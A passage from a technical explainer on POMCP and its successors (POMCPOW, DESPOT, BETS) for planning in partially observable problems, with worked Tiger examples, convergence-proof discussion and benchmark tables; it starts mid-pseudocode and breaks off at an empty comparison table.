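 7      for every action a, add ha with N(ha) = 0, V(ha) = 0
 8      return ROLLOUT(s, h, depth)
 9  choose the a that maximises V(ha) + c √(log N(h) / N(ha))
10  (s′, o, r) ← simulator(s, a)
11  R ← r + γ · SIMULATE(s′, hao, depth + 1)
12  add s to B(h)
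13  N(h) ← N(h) + 1 and N(ha) ← N(ha) + 1
14  V(ha) ← V(ha) + (R − V(ha)) / N(ha)
15  return R

ROLLOUT(s, h, depth)
16  if γ^depth < ε: return 0
17  choose a by the rollout policy
18  (s′, o, r) ← simulator(s, a)
19  return r + γ · ROLLOUT(s′, hao, depth + 1)
```

Lines 1 to 4 are the outer loop. Every simulation starts with one guess at the hidden state, drawn from the agent's current belief. Before the first real move, no particles are stored, so line 2 draws from the problem's starting distribution instead.

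Line 5 ends a simulation once discounting has made further rewards negligible. Silver and Veness set ε to 0.01, which limits a simulation to about 90 steps when γ = 0.95. When a simulation reaches a history that isn't yet in the tree, lines 6 to 8 add it and estimate its value with a rollout.

In line 9, UCB1 chooses an action using only the counts and averages stored for the history, not the sampled state s, because the real agent will not know the state when it has to choose. In line 10, the simulator takes s and the action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The observation determines which node comes next, and line 11 passes the next state to that node.

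On the way back up the tree, lines 12 to 15 store the state as a particle, increase the counts and move the average towards the new return R. R is the reward from this step plus the discounted rewards from later steps. The formula in line 14 computes the ordinary average without storing the old returns.

The constant c has to match the scale of the rewards. Silver and Veness set it to the difference between the highest return in trial runs with c = 0 and the lowest return in trial rollouts. The documentation of pomdp_py, a Python library for POMDPs, uses 110 for the Tiger problem, the difference between the prize of 10 and the penalty of −100.

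### Six simulations of Tiger

Suppose an agent in Tiger has three steps left, believes the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and does not discount future rewards. The rollout policy chooses actions at random, and c is 110. The table starts with the second simulation because the first only creates the root's three action nodes. The random draws are invented, but the choices in the tree follow the algorithm.

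| Simulation | Tiger is on the | Steps in the tree | Rollout | Return | New average at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | listen (−1), growl on the left | listen, listen | −3 | listen: −3 (1 try) |
| 2 | right | open left (+10), growl on the right | listen, listen | 8 | open left: 8 (1 try) |
| 3 | right | open right (−100), growl on the left | listen, open the prize door | −91 | open right: −91 (1 try) |
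| 4 | left | open left (−100), growl on the left | listen, listen | −102 | open left: −47 (2 tries) |
| 5 | left | listen (−1), growl on the left, listen (−1), growl on the left | open right (+10) | 8 | listen: 2.5 (2 tries) |
| 6 | right | listen (−1), growl on the left, open right (−100), growl on the right | listen | −102 | listen: −32.3 (3 tries) |

The first three simulations each try a different action. The exploration bonuses are then equal, so simulation 4 opens the left-hand door, which has the best average after one lucky try. This time the tiger is there, and the average falls to −47. By coincidence, this is the exact expected value of opening a door without listening first and then listening twice.

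Before simulation 5, the scores with their bonuses are 126.5 for listening, 44.6 for the left-hand door and 38.5 for the right-hand door, so the simulated agent listens. It hears a growl on the left. Simulation 1 has already added this history to the tree, so UCB1 also chooses the next action. The agent listens again and hears the same growl, and the rollout then happens to open the correct door. In simulation 6 the agent also listens first and hears a growl on the left, but this time the growl is misleading. At the node for "listened, heard a growl on the left", the agent opens the right-hand door for the first time from that node and loses 100.

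That node now holds two particles, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right. At the root, the average for listening has fallen sharply, though averages over so few simulations depend mostly on chance. The scores are now 52.7 for listening, 57.1 for the left-hand door and 56.2 for the right-hand door, so the next simulation will open the left-hand door again.

The estimates become more stable with more simulations. In *Validation for POUCT in pomdp-py*, the GitHub user zkytony ran 100,000 simulations of the same three-step problem with γ = 0.95 and c = 50. The first simulation created the root, 99,989 chose listening, and the remaining ten chose one of the two doors. The estimated value was 2.16, compared with 2.31 from an exact solver.

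### Why the tree needs no beliefs

The average at each node correctly accounts for the agent's uncertainty about where the tiger is, even though each simulation assumes a single location and the algorithm never explicitly applies Bayes' rule. This works because the simulated observations determine which nodes a simulation reaches, so each node averages over tiger locations in proportion to their probability given the observations leading to it.

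If 1,000 simulations start from a 50/50 belief and listen, about 500 have the tiger on the left, and 425 of these produce a growl on the left. Of the 500 with the tiger on the right, 75 produce a growl on the left by mistake. The node for a growl on the left therefore receives 500 simulations, and 85% of them have the tiger on the left, which matches the belief of 0.85 given by Bayes' rule. If all 500 then opened the right-hand door, their average reward would be (425 × 10 − 75 × 100) / 500 = −6.5, the correct value of opening that door at that belief.

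At the node for any history, a hidden state appears in proportion to its probability at the root multiplied by the probability that it leads to the observations in that history. This product is the numerator in Bayes' rule, and averaging over all visits to the node normalizes it, as dividing by the denominator would. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, call the technique root sampling because the algorithm draws from a belief only at the root.

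Monte Carlo tree search can plan with beliefs only because UCB1 chooses actions without using the sampled state. If simulations opened the right-hand door only when the tiger was on the left, the node for that action would contain only successes. A rollout policy that used the hidden state would also make the value estimates for new nodes too high. In the Tiger problem, it could earn a reward of 10 at every step, so listening would appear to have no benefit.

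The proportions in zkytony's tree closely match the exact probabilities. After a first growl on the left and a second listen, 37,173 simulations heard another growl on the left and 12,606 heard one on the right. The left's share is 74.7%, and the exact probability is 74.5%. After two growls on the left, opening the right-hand door on the last step had an average reward of 6.55. Each of these simulations earned either 10 or −100, so the tiger must have been on the left in 96.9% of them. Bayes' rule gives 97.0%.

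Katt and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent that does not know the rules of its world. A simulation can draw one possible set of rules at the root and use it throughout. In the limit, this gives the same distribution over complete histories of states, actions and observations as updating the estimate of the rules at every step.

Root sampling requires the reward to depend only on the state and the action. The expected reward at a belief is then an average over states, which the simulations estimate without bias. Thomas and colleagues studied problems in which the reward depends on the belief itself, such as a museum guard who earns a reward for being sufficiently sure where a visitor is. A single sampled state does not show how sure the guard is, so their version of POMCP sends a small bag of particles down the tree with each simulated state and uses it to estimate the belief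 at each node.

### From one decision to the next

After the search, the agent takes the action a with the highest average and receives a real observation o. POMCP then makes the node hao the new root and discards the rest of the tree, since all other histories have become impossible. The particles at hao become the agent's new belief, and the next search reuses the counts and averages below that node. If zkytony's agent heard a growl on the left after listening, it would begin its second decision with nearly 50,000 simulations already in the tree.

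The particles can serve as a belief because of the sorting described above. *Medical follow-up optimization* (2024), which adapts POMCP to planning patients' follow-up visits, notes that as the number of simulations grows, the particles at each node converge to the true distribution of hidden states given the history.

Silver and Veness also describe how to update a set of K particles without a tree. The planner picks a particle at random and passes it to the simulator with the action the agent actually took. If the simulated observation matches the real one, the planner keeps the resulting state. Otherwise, it discards that state. It repeats this until it has K new particles. In Tiger, if the agent listens when its belief is 50/50, it hears a growl on the left with probability one half, so the planner keeps about half of the simulated states. An observation with a probability of one in a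 thousand would take about a thousand simulator calls for each new particle.

This is an unweighted particle filter, because every particle counts equally. It needs only a simulator, but an unlikely observation may leave it with few or no particles, a problem known as particle deprivation. A weighted filter keeps every simulated state and weights it by the probability of the real observation given that state, which requires a formula for that probability.

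If the belief is small enough to compute exactly, the planner can update it at the root with Bayes' rule and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Silver and Veness call this simpler version PO-UCT. In pomdp_py, updating a POMCP planner also updates the agent's belief, while a PO-UCT user has to update the belief separately. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses POMCP to model people playing a trust game and allows the beliefs at the nodes to come from either Bayes' rule or root sampling.

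### What the convergence proof shows

Silver and Veness prove that with enough simulations PO-UCT finds the true value of every action. They show that PO-UCT is a form of UCT, so what Kocsis and Szepesvári proved about UCT also applies to PO-UCT.

It begins by defining an MDP whose states are histories. Taking action a after history h leads to the history hao with probability

Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a),

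and earns the reward Σₛ b(s)R(s, a), where b is the belief after h. The agent always knows its own history, so this MDP is fully observed. Two lemmas connect it to the POMDP:

- Every policy has the same value in the history MDP as in the POMDP. At the last step the expected rewards are equal by definition. Working backwards, each earlier value is the same sum of rewards and later values in both problems.
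- Every policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities, whether a program samples them from the history MDP or draws a hidden state at the start and carries it along. This is the sorting argument in general form, and its proof works forwards one step at a time.

PO-UCT's simulations therefore have the same distribution as UCT's simulations on the history MDP, but PO-UCT doesn't have to build that MDP.

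The analysis of UCT starts at the bottom of the tree. With one step left, choosing an action is an ordinary bandit problem, so UCB1 tries each worse action only about log N times in N visits. Each such try lowers the total return by a bounded amount, so the average return falls short of the best value by on the order of log N / N. One level up, the problem is harder because an action's expected return changes as the choices below it improve. Kocsis and Szepesvári show that if the average returns converge fast enough at one level, they also do so at the level above, and so by induction at the root. This requires a large enough exploration bonus in UCB1, so they multiply the bonus by the horizon.

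According to the theorem, PO-UCT's value estimate V(h) converges in probability to the optimal value for every history that starts from the current one, given a suitable c. Its bias, the difference between the expected estimate and the true value, is O(log N(h) / N(h)). In zkytony's run with two steps left, the exact value of listening first was −1.95 and the estimate was −2.034. After one growl the agent should listen again, but 1,867 of the 100,000 simulations opened a door at that point, and including their returns in the average accounts for the entire difference. The bias usually grows with the horizon. With four steps left, the exact value was 1.80, and the estimate was 1.47 after 100,000 simulations and 1.57 after 200,000.

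The bound does not cover random error, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries. The reward for opening a door at 50/50 has a standard deviation of 55, so reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 3,000 tries. The theorem also does not establish how many simulations are enough in practice. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls as a power of the number of simulations, but the exponent contains the factor (Δ/36)², where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and another. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1, this factor is less than one hundred-thousandth. Their paper only sketches the main proof, and later researchers have criticised the analysis.

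The theorem also assumes that the belief at the root is exact. This holds for PO-UCT, and for POMCP at its first decision if it can draw fresh states from the correct starting distribution. After that, POMCP relies on a finite set of particles. If these misrepresent the true belief, then with more simulations the search will converge to the best action for the wrong belief. Silver and Veness note that the particles approach the true belief as their number grows, but the theorem does not bound the error from having too few.

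### The experiments of 2010

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on RockSample, Battleship and a version of Pac-Man. RockSample (n, k) is the problem of the rover with a noisy sensor, on an n-by-n grid with k rocks. They compared POMCP with three "full-width" planners, SARSOP, AEMS2 and HSVI-BFS, which take every possible action, observation and next state into account. The last two plan online, using values that PBVI computed beforehand. They also ran a planner that uses rollouts but no tree. It tries every action the same number of times, completes each simulation with the rollout policy, and picks the action with the best average. The table gives average discounted rewards.

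| | RockSample (7, 8) | RockSample (11, 11) | RockSample (15, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 12,544 | 247,808 | 7,372,800 |
| AEMS2 | 21.37 | – | – |
| HSVI-BFS | 21.46 | – | – |
| SARSOP | 21.39 | 21.56 | – |
| POMCP | 20.71 | 20.01 | 15.32 |
| Rollouts without a tree | 9.46 | 8.70 | 7.56 |

The online planners had one second per move, while SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance. POMCP earned 97% and 93% of SARSOP's reward on the two smaller problems, and Silver and Veness report that it matched SARSOP on (11, 11) when it had four seconds. The full-width planners could not run on (15, 15), so without a reference score we can't tell how much of the drop to 15.32 comes from a harder problem and how much from a weaker search.

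The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because the planners had different information. The full-width planners had an exact factored model, which describes the rover's position and the quality of each rock separately. POMCP had only a simulator of the whole state, but it also had advice about which actions were likely to be good. The scores for the full-width planners also come from earlier papers, so the computing times are only roughly comparable.

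Silver and Veness call the recommended actions "preferred actions". In RockSample, the planner counts how often the sensor has reported each rock as valuable or worthless. Sampling a rock is preferred if the rock has more good reports than bad ones, and leaving the map is preferred if all the remaining rocks have more bad reports. Rollouts choose only among preferred actions. In the tree, each preferred action starts with a high value and a count of 10, as if ten simulations had already gone well, while the others start with a low value and a count of zero. Returns from actual simulations gradually outweigh these initial values, so poor recommendations slow the search but do not change what it converges to.

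Rollouts supply the first value estimate for every new node, and *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023) notes that all the values in the tree depend heavily on the rollout policy. *POrTAL* (2025) points out that few random rollouts earn anything when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so they can be nearly useless in such tasks.

The tree more than doubled the reward in every version of RockSample. Without a tree, the planner values each action as if the agent would follow the rollout policy from then on, so it underestimates the benefit of gathering information now and using it well later. Tiger is a simple example. A random action there earns −30.3 on average whatever the agent knows, because one door always has the prize and the other the tiger. Random rollouts therefore add the same amount to every option, and the planner compares only immediate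 rewards. It opens a door once its belief that the prize is there exceeds 0.9. With the usual listening accuracy, this happens when it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other, which is also the best long-run policy with discounting. When listening is only 65% reliable, it opens a door at a lead of four growls, although Kaelbling and colleagues found that five is best.

In Battleship, the planner fires at one cell at a time until it has sunk every ship. Each shot has a reward of −1 and the last hit adds 100, so the total reward is the number of shots saved compared with firing at the whole grid. No two ships may touch, even diagonally, so the cells diagonal to a hit cannot contain a ship, and preferred actions exclude them. On average, POMCP finished more than 50 shots sooner than random fire and more than 25 sooner than random fire at preferred cells, which Silver and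 Veness say is how many people play. With more simulations, it did almost as well without preferred actions, because its particles are consistent with the rules of the game and so never place ships in the excluded cells.

However, the tree helped little in Battleship, where plain rollouts from the same particles did nearly as well. Silver and Veness explain that the shots differ only slightly in value while the returns vary widely, so telling shots apart takes many simulations. Most of the success in this problem, which has 10¹⁸ states, therefore came from sampling plausible ship positions rather than looking several moves ahead. The planner also had to keep its particles varied, so after each shot it created new ones by swapping or moving ships in existing particles and kept those that were legal.

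The tree made a larger difference in PocMan, where the player moves through a 17-by-19 maze without seeing all of it. Ten yes-or-no signals indicate whether a ghost is visible in each direction, whether one is close enough to hear, where the walls are and whether food is nearby, which gives 1,024 possible observations. There are about 10⁵⁶ states and four actions. The reward is +10 for eating a food pellet, +25 for eating a ghost, −100 for dying and −1 for each step.

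| Average undiscounted return in PocMan | POMCP | Rollouts without a tree |
|---|---|---|
| All actions equal | 260 | 130 |
| With preferred actions | over 300 | 230 |

In PocMan, the preferred actions are to avoid visible ghosts and not turn back, or to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Using them added 100 points to the score of plain rollouts but only about 40 to POMCP's, which suggests that the tree search had already found much of what they offer. POMCP without preferred actions also beat rollouts with them. No full-width planner could run on PocMan, so these scores show that the tree helps but not how close POMCP came to the best possible play.

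## Where does POMCP fail, and what do later tree searches change?

Later work traced POMCP's failures to too few particles, too many possible observations, an exploration rule that recovers slowly from a bad start, and rollouts that provide little information about distant rewards.

### Running out of particles

After each move, POMCP keeps only the particles at the node for the action it took and the observation it received. If that observation has probability p, collecting K particles takes about K/p simulations of the action, so collecting 1,000 particles at p = 0.001 takes about a million. A planner that ran only 1,000 simulations would get one particle on average. With probability 0.37 it would get none and have no state from which to start the next search. If it got only one, it would plan as if that state were certain.

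Running more simulations later doesn't bring back lost states. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* that resampling only copies states already in the set, so the set shrinks to a few distinct states over time. If transitions are deterministic, the copies stay identical. The true value of a hidden quantity that never changes, such as a person's goal, is therefore especially easy to lose from the set.

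One fix is reinvigoration, which creates new particles by altering existing ones. Silver and Veness did this in Battleship by swapping and moving ships. It works well if the programmer knows which alterations are consistent with the history, and these differ from problem to problem.

Another repair is to weight the particles. If 1,000 particles are evenly split between the two doors in Tiger and the agent hears a growl on the left, a weighted filter keeps them all, giving a weight of 0.85 to those with the tiger on the left and 0.15 to the rest. A rare observation then needs no more simulator calls than a common one. But an observation may be so informative that nearly all the weight falls on a few particles. If it is impossible in every sampled state, all the weights are zero. Solinas and colleagues cite a result that the number of particles needed to keep the weight from concentrating on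 a few grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

The planner can also track the belief outside the tree, with a separate filter whose size does not depend on how many simulations reach a node. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) did this in all their experiments in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*. They discarded the tree after each move, losing POMCP's reuse of earlier simulations. The planner in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* stores no current belief. It draws a state from the initial belief, replays the history from there, and uses logic to check which facts must now be true. This requires describing the problem in true-or-false facts.

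### When no two observations are the same

Suppose the agent in Tiger had a microphone that gave the direction of the growl as a real number instead of "left" or "right". No two simulations would produce the same number, so each simulated listen would open a new branch, and the tree would never grow beyond its first layer. A sensor with very many possible readings has nearly the same effect.

Progressive widening limits the number of observation branches below an action to about kNᵅ, where N is the number of times simulations have tried the action, and k and α are constants. With k = 4 and α = 0.1, the limit is about eight branches after 1,000 tries. When an action is at its limit, the planner sends each simulation down an existing branch, chosen with probability proportional to how often the simulator has generated it. Continuous actions need a similar limit because UCB1 tries every untried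 action before repeating any. Double progressive widening limits both actions and observations.

The tree can now grow deeper. But in a direct extension of POMCP, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer call POMCP-DPW, each node below the root holds only one particle, because only one simulation ever generated that exact observation. Every later simulation that reaches the node continues from the same stored state. If that state has the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door succeeds every time. In the tree, a single listen therefore appears to reveal the tiger's location with certainty.

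QMDP makes the same assumption deliberately. It averages over the belief the values that actions would have in the fully observed problem:

Q_MDP(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a).

In Tiger with γ = 0.95, an agent that always saw the tiger would earn a total discounted reward of 200. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189 and opening a door at −45 + 190 = 145. It chooses to listen, but only because listening loses the least reward on the current step. If the agent could also wait without hearing anything, for a reward of 0, QMDP would value waiting at 190. The agent would then wait forever and earn nothing, while the best plan would still be worth about 19.4.

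Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a modified version of POMCP-DPW converges to the QMDP values when states and observations are continuous. More computation therefore brings it closer to the wrong values, although QMDP is a useful approximation for many problems.

Their first remedy, POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening), changes what happens after the tree chooses an action:

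1. Run the simulator to get a next state s′ and an observation o.
2. If the action has reached its limit on branches, replace o with one of the existing observations.
3. Add s′ to the particles at the node for o, weighted by the probability of observing o in s′.
4. Draw a state from that node's weighted particles and continue the simulation from there. At a new node, start a rollout instead.

Step 2 may pair a state with an observation that the state did not produce, and the weight in step 3 corrects for this. For example, a state with the tiger on the right gets a low weight at a node for a growl from the far left. Nodes that simulations visit often collect more particles, so beliefs are most detailed where the search uses them most.

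The second remedy, PFT-DPW (particle filter trees with double progressive widening), passes a set of particles down the tree instead of a single state. Each node holds a fixed number of particles, and 20 were enough in the experiments. Each new node takes more computation than in POMCPOW, but the reward can depend on the belief, as in the museum guard's problem.

Both algorithms need a formula for the relative probability of an observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that this requirement is minor, because particle filters in robotics usually need such a formula anyway and an approximate one may be good enough.

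They tested the algorithms on problems that include these four:

- **Light Dark:** an agent on a line earns 100 for stopping at 0 and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else. Each step costs 1. Its position sensor is accurate only near 10, so the best plan is to go to the light first and then return.
- **Sub Hunt:** a submarine hunts another one. Active sonar finds the enemy at any range but alerts it, which lowers the chance of a hit to 60%.
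- **Van der Pol Tag:** an agent chases a moving target and can pay 5 for an accurate reading of where it is. States, actions and observations are all continuous.
- **Multilane:** a car has to change lanes three times among drivers whose habits it does not know. It learns about them simply by watching.

The table gives average rewards with one second of planning per move. DESPOT is a tree search that plans using a fixed set of sampled futures.

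| | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Van der Pol Tag | Multilane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 29.3 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – | – |
| POMCP-DPW | −7.3 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | – | 36.0 |
| POMCP on a discretised version | 61.1 | 28.0 | 14.7 | – |

In Light Dark and Sub Hunt, POMCP-DPW and DESPOT scored almost the same as QMDP, as the theory predicts. POMCP with sensor readings divided into a finite number of values was the best planner in Light Dark, where an observation is one number, but it did no better than QMDP in Sub Hunt, where an observation is eight sonar readings. The weighted planners' advantage did not carry over to Multilane, where the agent receives information without having to act to gather it. There the depth and quality of the tree mattered more than the detail of the beliefs.

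Sunberg and Kochenderfer did not prove that their two algorithms converge, but *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) gives a proof for planning with particle beliefs in general. It defines an MDP in which each state is a set of weighted particles, and bounds the difference between the optimal action values in this MDP and those in the original POMDP. It then shows that an agent that replans in the particle MDP after each observation will be close to optimal in the POMDP. A programmer can therefore take an algorithm for fully observed problems and run it on sets of particles. The paper does this with a planner, Sparse-PFT, which performed better with more particles when the other settings stayed fixed. In a problem with many hidden variables, however, an accurate approximation may need more particles than a computer can handle.

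When actions are continuous, the search must also choose which action to add each time the limit allows a new one. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) proposes a rule for this choice. The paper also claims the first global convergence guarantee for a solver of POMDPs with continuous states, actions and observations.

### Slow recovery from a bad start

UCB1 increases the bonus of a neglected action only logarithmically, so the search may take a very long time to retry a good action that looks bad at first. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first appeared in 2007) constructs a problem in which this happens at every level of the tree.

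The search chooses up to D times in a row whether to stop or continue. Stopping at step d gives a reward of (D − d)/D, and continuing to the end gives 1. With D = 10, the reward for stopping falls from 0.9 at the first step to 0.8 at the second and 0 at the last. The best plan is to continue at every step. But until a simulation reaches the end, the returns from continuing at any step except the last are lower than the return from stopping there.

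UCB1 continues at the first step only when the bonus makes up for a difference of at least 1/D. With the constant that Coquelin and Munos use, continuing n times takes at least exp(n / (2D²)) simulations in total. With D = 10, continuing 2,000 times takes at least 22,000 simulations, and continuing 4,000 times takes at least 485 million. The second step has the same problem, and simulations reach it only when they continue at the first. Coquelin and Munos conclude that the number of simulations before UCT first finds the reward of 1 can grow as a tower of D − 1 nested exponentials.

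UCT eventually finds the reward because an action's exploration bonus keeps growing until the action is tried again. A much larger bonus near the root would prevent the worst delays. Coquelin and Munos analyse a bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth, but it makes the search try both actions almost equally often for an exponentially long time, even when one is clearly better.

In *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) designed a small POMDP that misleads POMCP in a similar way. A man is crossing a bridge with ten positions in the dark. He starts near one end and can move forwards, move back or call for rescue. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last step off the bridge, which has a reward of 0. Calling for rescue has a reward of −20 minus his distance from the start. He gets no observations, so a plan is a list of actions. There are fewer than 180,000 plans of up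 to ten steps, and a program that checked them all would find that he should keep walking, which gives an average return of −7.40.

POMCP scored −20.00. Its rollouts called for rescue at once, so a simulation that walked forwards before the rollout began was penalised for the extra steps and then penalised more heavily for the rescue. Walking therefore looked worse than calling for rescue immediately until a simulation crossed the whole bridge. Ye and colleagues note that a larger exploration constant helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. SARSOP and DESPOT both found the best plan, even though DESPOT's default policy was also to call for rescue.

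### The gap in the convergence proof

Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof supporting UCT's logarithmic bonus also has a flaw. It requires the probability of a large deviation in a node's average return to fall exponentially. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain that the argument for this uses a lemma about independent quantities. In a tree they are not independent, because each choice depends on the results of earlier simulations further down. Earlier research on ordinary bandit problems found that, under UCB, the probability of a large deviation falls only polynomially, even when the payoffs are independent.

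Their corrected version of UCT replaces the logarithmic bonus with a larger polynomial one. For an action tried s times at a node with t visits, the bonus is proportional to t^(1/4) / s^(1/2) instead of √(log t / s). Ignoring constants, the polynomial bonus for an action with 100 tries rises from 1.0 to 3.2 as the node goes from 10,000 visits to a million, while the logarithmic bonus rises from 0.30 to 0.37. The search will therefore return to a neglected action much sooner.

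With this bonus, Shah and colleagues prove that after n simulations the error in the estimated value at the root is at most

δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where ε₀ is the error of the value estimates at the leaves and δ is a constant below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree. The second term shrinks as simulations accumulate. The first does not, so better estimates at the leaves lead to a better final answer. The authors also point out that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, used a bonus proportional to t^(1/2) / s, which is closer to theirs than to the logarithmic one.

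Silver and Veness's convergence theorem for PO-UCT relies on the flawed proof. The 2019 correction by Shah and colleagues does not fully restore the theorem because it covers only deterministic transitions, as *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) notes, and the next observation in a tree of histories is usually random. The 2025 paper extends the result to random transitions with fixed probabilities. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) had proved a similar result for a search that replaces the plain average with a power mean, which can give more weight to high returns. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends that analysis to continuous actions, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that take risk into account as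 well as expected return.

These proofs show that searches with a polynomial bonus converge, but they do not rule out the bad worst case. Coquelin and Munos had already considered a bonus of the same form as the 2019 paper's and concluded that the delay could still grow doubly exponentially with depth. The newer theorems do not apply directly to POMCP as Silver and Veness published it, because it uses the logarithmic bonus.

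### DESPOT's fixed scenarios

DESPOT (determinized sparse partially observable tree) replaces both UCB1 and the fresh random draws in each simulation. Before the search begins, it samples K scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that settle every chance event. In Tiger, a scenario might start with the tiger on the left and continue with 0.31 and 0.92. Since listening is 85% reliable, a number up to 0.85 produces a correct growl and a higher one produces a misleading growl. If the agent listens twice in this scenario, it hears the tiger on the left and then on the right. DESPOT tests every plan on the same scenarios, so no plan looks better just because it got luckier random draws.

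The tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With K scenarios and depth D, it has on the order of |A|ᴰK nodes, whereas the full tree has on the order of |A|ᴰ|O|ᴰ. Laser Tag, a version of Tag in which the robot does not know its own position and measures distances with a laser, has five actions and about 1.5 million possible observations. At depth three, the full tree has about 4 × 10²⁰ nodes, while a tree built from 500 scenarios has about 62,500.

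DESPOT explores this tree much as HSVI and SARSOP explore theirs, using upper and lower bounds on the value of each node. The lower bound initially comes from running a default policy. DESPOT gets across the bridge because it ranks actions by their upper bounds rather than their average return so far, so a few bad returns cannot make it neglect a good action for long.

A plan based on a fixed sample of scenarios may exploit accidents of the sample. Ye and colleagues demonstrate this with an adventurer who can drive towards a treasure. Every move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, so the best choice is to stay put. They built 1,000 trees with 500 scenarios each. Staying put came out best in every tree when the treasure had two possible values, but driving came out best in about half of them when it had 50. The sensor readings had divided the scenarios into so many branches that each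 had only a handful left, and in some branches the vehicle happened to survive.

DESPOT therefore maximises a regularised value,

V̂(π) − λ|π|,

where V̂(π) is the average return of plan π over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision points in the plan, and λ is a constant. A more elaborate plan has to earn enough extra reward to justify its size. This raised the adventurer's average reward from −6.06 to the optimal 0, and raised the score in PocMan from 270 to 318. In RockSample, which has only three observations, the best setting was λ = 0.

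The guarantee compares DESPOT's plan π̂ with any other plan π. With high probability,

V(π̂) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 + α) · V(π) − error,

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. The main part of the error is proportional to |π| ln(KD|A||O|) / (αK). It is small if some good plan is small and there are enough scenarios. Because of the logarithm, the number of observations matters very little. With 500 scenarios and a depth of 90, the logarithm is 15.7 for Tag and 26.5 for Laser Tag, although Laser Tag has 50,000 times as many observations.

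The bound is loose in practice. With the same settings, it guarantees nothing in Tag for any α if the comparison plan has ten or more decision points. The bound explains why small plans and many scenarios help, but not why 500 scenarios work as well as they do.

Ye and colleagues gave each online planner one second per move:

| | Tag | Laser Tag | RockSample (15, 15) | PocMan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
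| POMCP | −7.14 | −19.58 | 12.23 | 294 |
| DESPOT | −6.23 | −8.45 | 18.64 | 318 |

Silver and Veness had reported 15.32 for POMCP on this version of RockSample, still below DESPOT's score. The large difference in Laser Tag is partly due to the rollouts. POMCP's rollout policy could use only the history, while DESPOT's default policy could also use the robot's most likely position. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave POMCP rollouts that used the simulated state, its score rose to −14.1, and POMCP-DPW reached −10.6. DESPOT scored −8.9 in the same test.

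### Learned values instead of rollouts

When random rollouts provide little information, a programmer can write a better rollout policy, but this requires knowledge of the problem. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* derives the policy automatically from a logical description of the problem. The simpler of its two heuristics estimates how many steps remain to the goal, assuming that actions never undo anything. Because it uses a single simulated state, it cannot account for the agent's lack of information. The second heuristic tracks a set of possible states and removes those that conflict with each simulated observation, which raises the estimated value of actions that rule out states.

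A planner can also learn its estimates. Like AlphaZero, BetaZero (Moss et al., 2024) learns from the results of its own searches. It trains one neural network to suggest actions and another to predict the return from a belief, which removes the need for rollouts. AssistanceZero, a planner for AI assistants, takes a similar approach.

A network needs a fixed-size description of the belief, so BetaZero uses the mean and standard deviation of the particles' features. Solinas and colleagues give an example of what this can leave out. Two cells may each contain an object. In one belief exactly one cell is occupied, and in the other either both are or neither is. Each cell is occupied with probability one half under both beliefs, so the means and standard deviations are identical. An action that is rewarded only when both cells are occupied is worthless under the first belief and valuable under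 the second, but the network has to assign it the same value.

Belief Embedding Tree Search (BETS) replaces the particles at each node with a learned list of numbers called an embedding. An encoder network turns a set of weighted states into an embedding, and a generator network turns an embedding back into sample states. To add a node, BETS generates a few hundred states from the parent's embedding, runs them through the simulator, weights them by the probability of the observation, and encodes the result. Because it draws new states at every update, the loss of distinct particles does not build up. For problems with several hidden variables, part of the encoder records how each pair varies together.

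The search also treats the root differently from the rest of the tree. It tries every root action equally often and starts each round of tries from the same sampled state with the same random numbers, so that differences between actions do not reflect luck. Below the root, it adds to each action's average a bonus proportional to

ρ(a) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where ρ(a) is largely the policy network's probability for the action. This has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's bonus. The value network evaluates each new leaf, and the search results at the root then serve as training targets for both networks. The encoder and generator learn from the true hidden state, which the simulator has to reveal during training.

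### How the planners compare in 2026

Solinas and colleagues compared BETS with BetaZero and three planners without learned parts, including AdaOPS, a 2021 planner that, like DESPOT, uses upper and lower bounds to prune its tree. The table gives average discounted rewards. The number after Light Dark is the position of the light, and the PocMan rewards differ from those of 2010.

| | BETS | BETS, policy network only | BetaZero | AdaOPS | DESPOT | POMCPOW |
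|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
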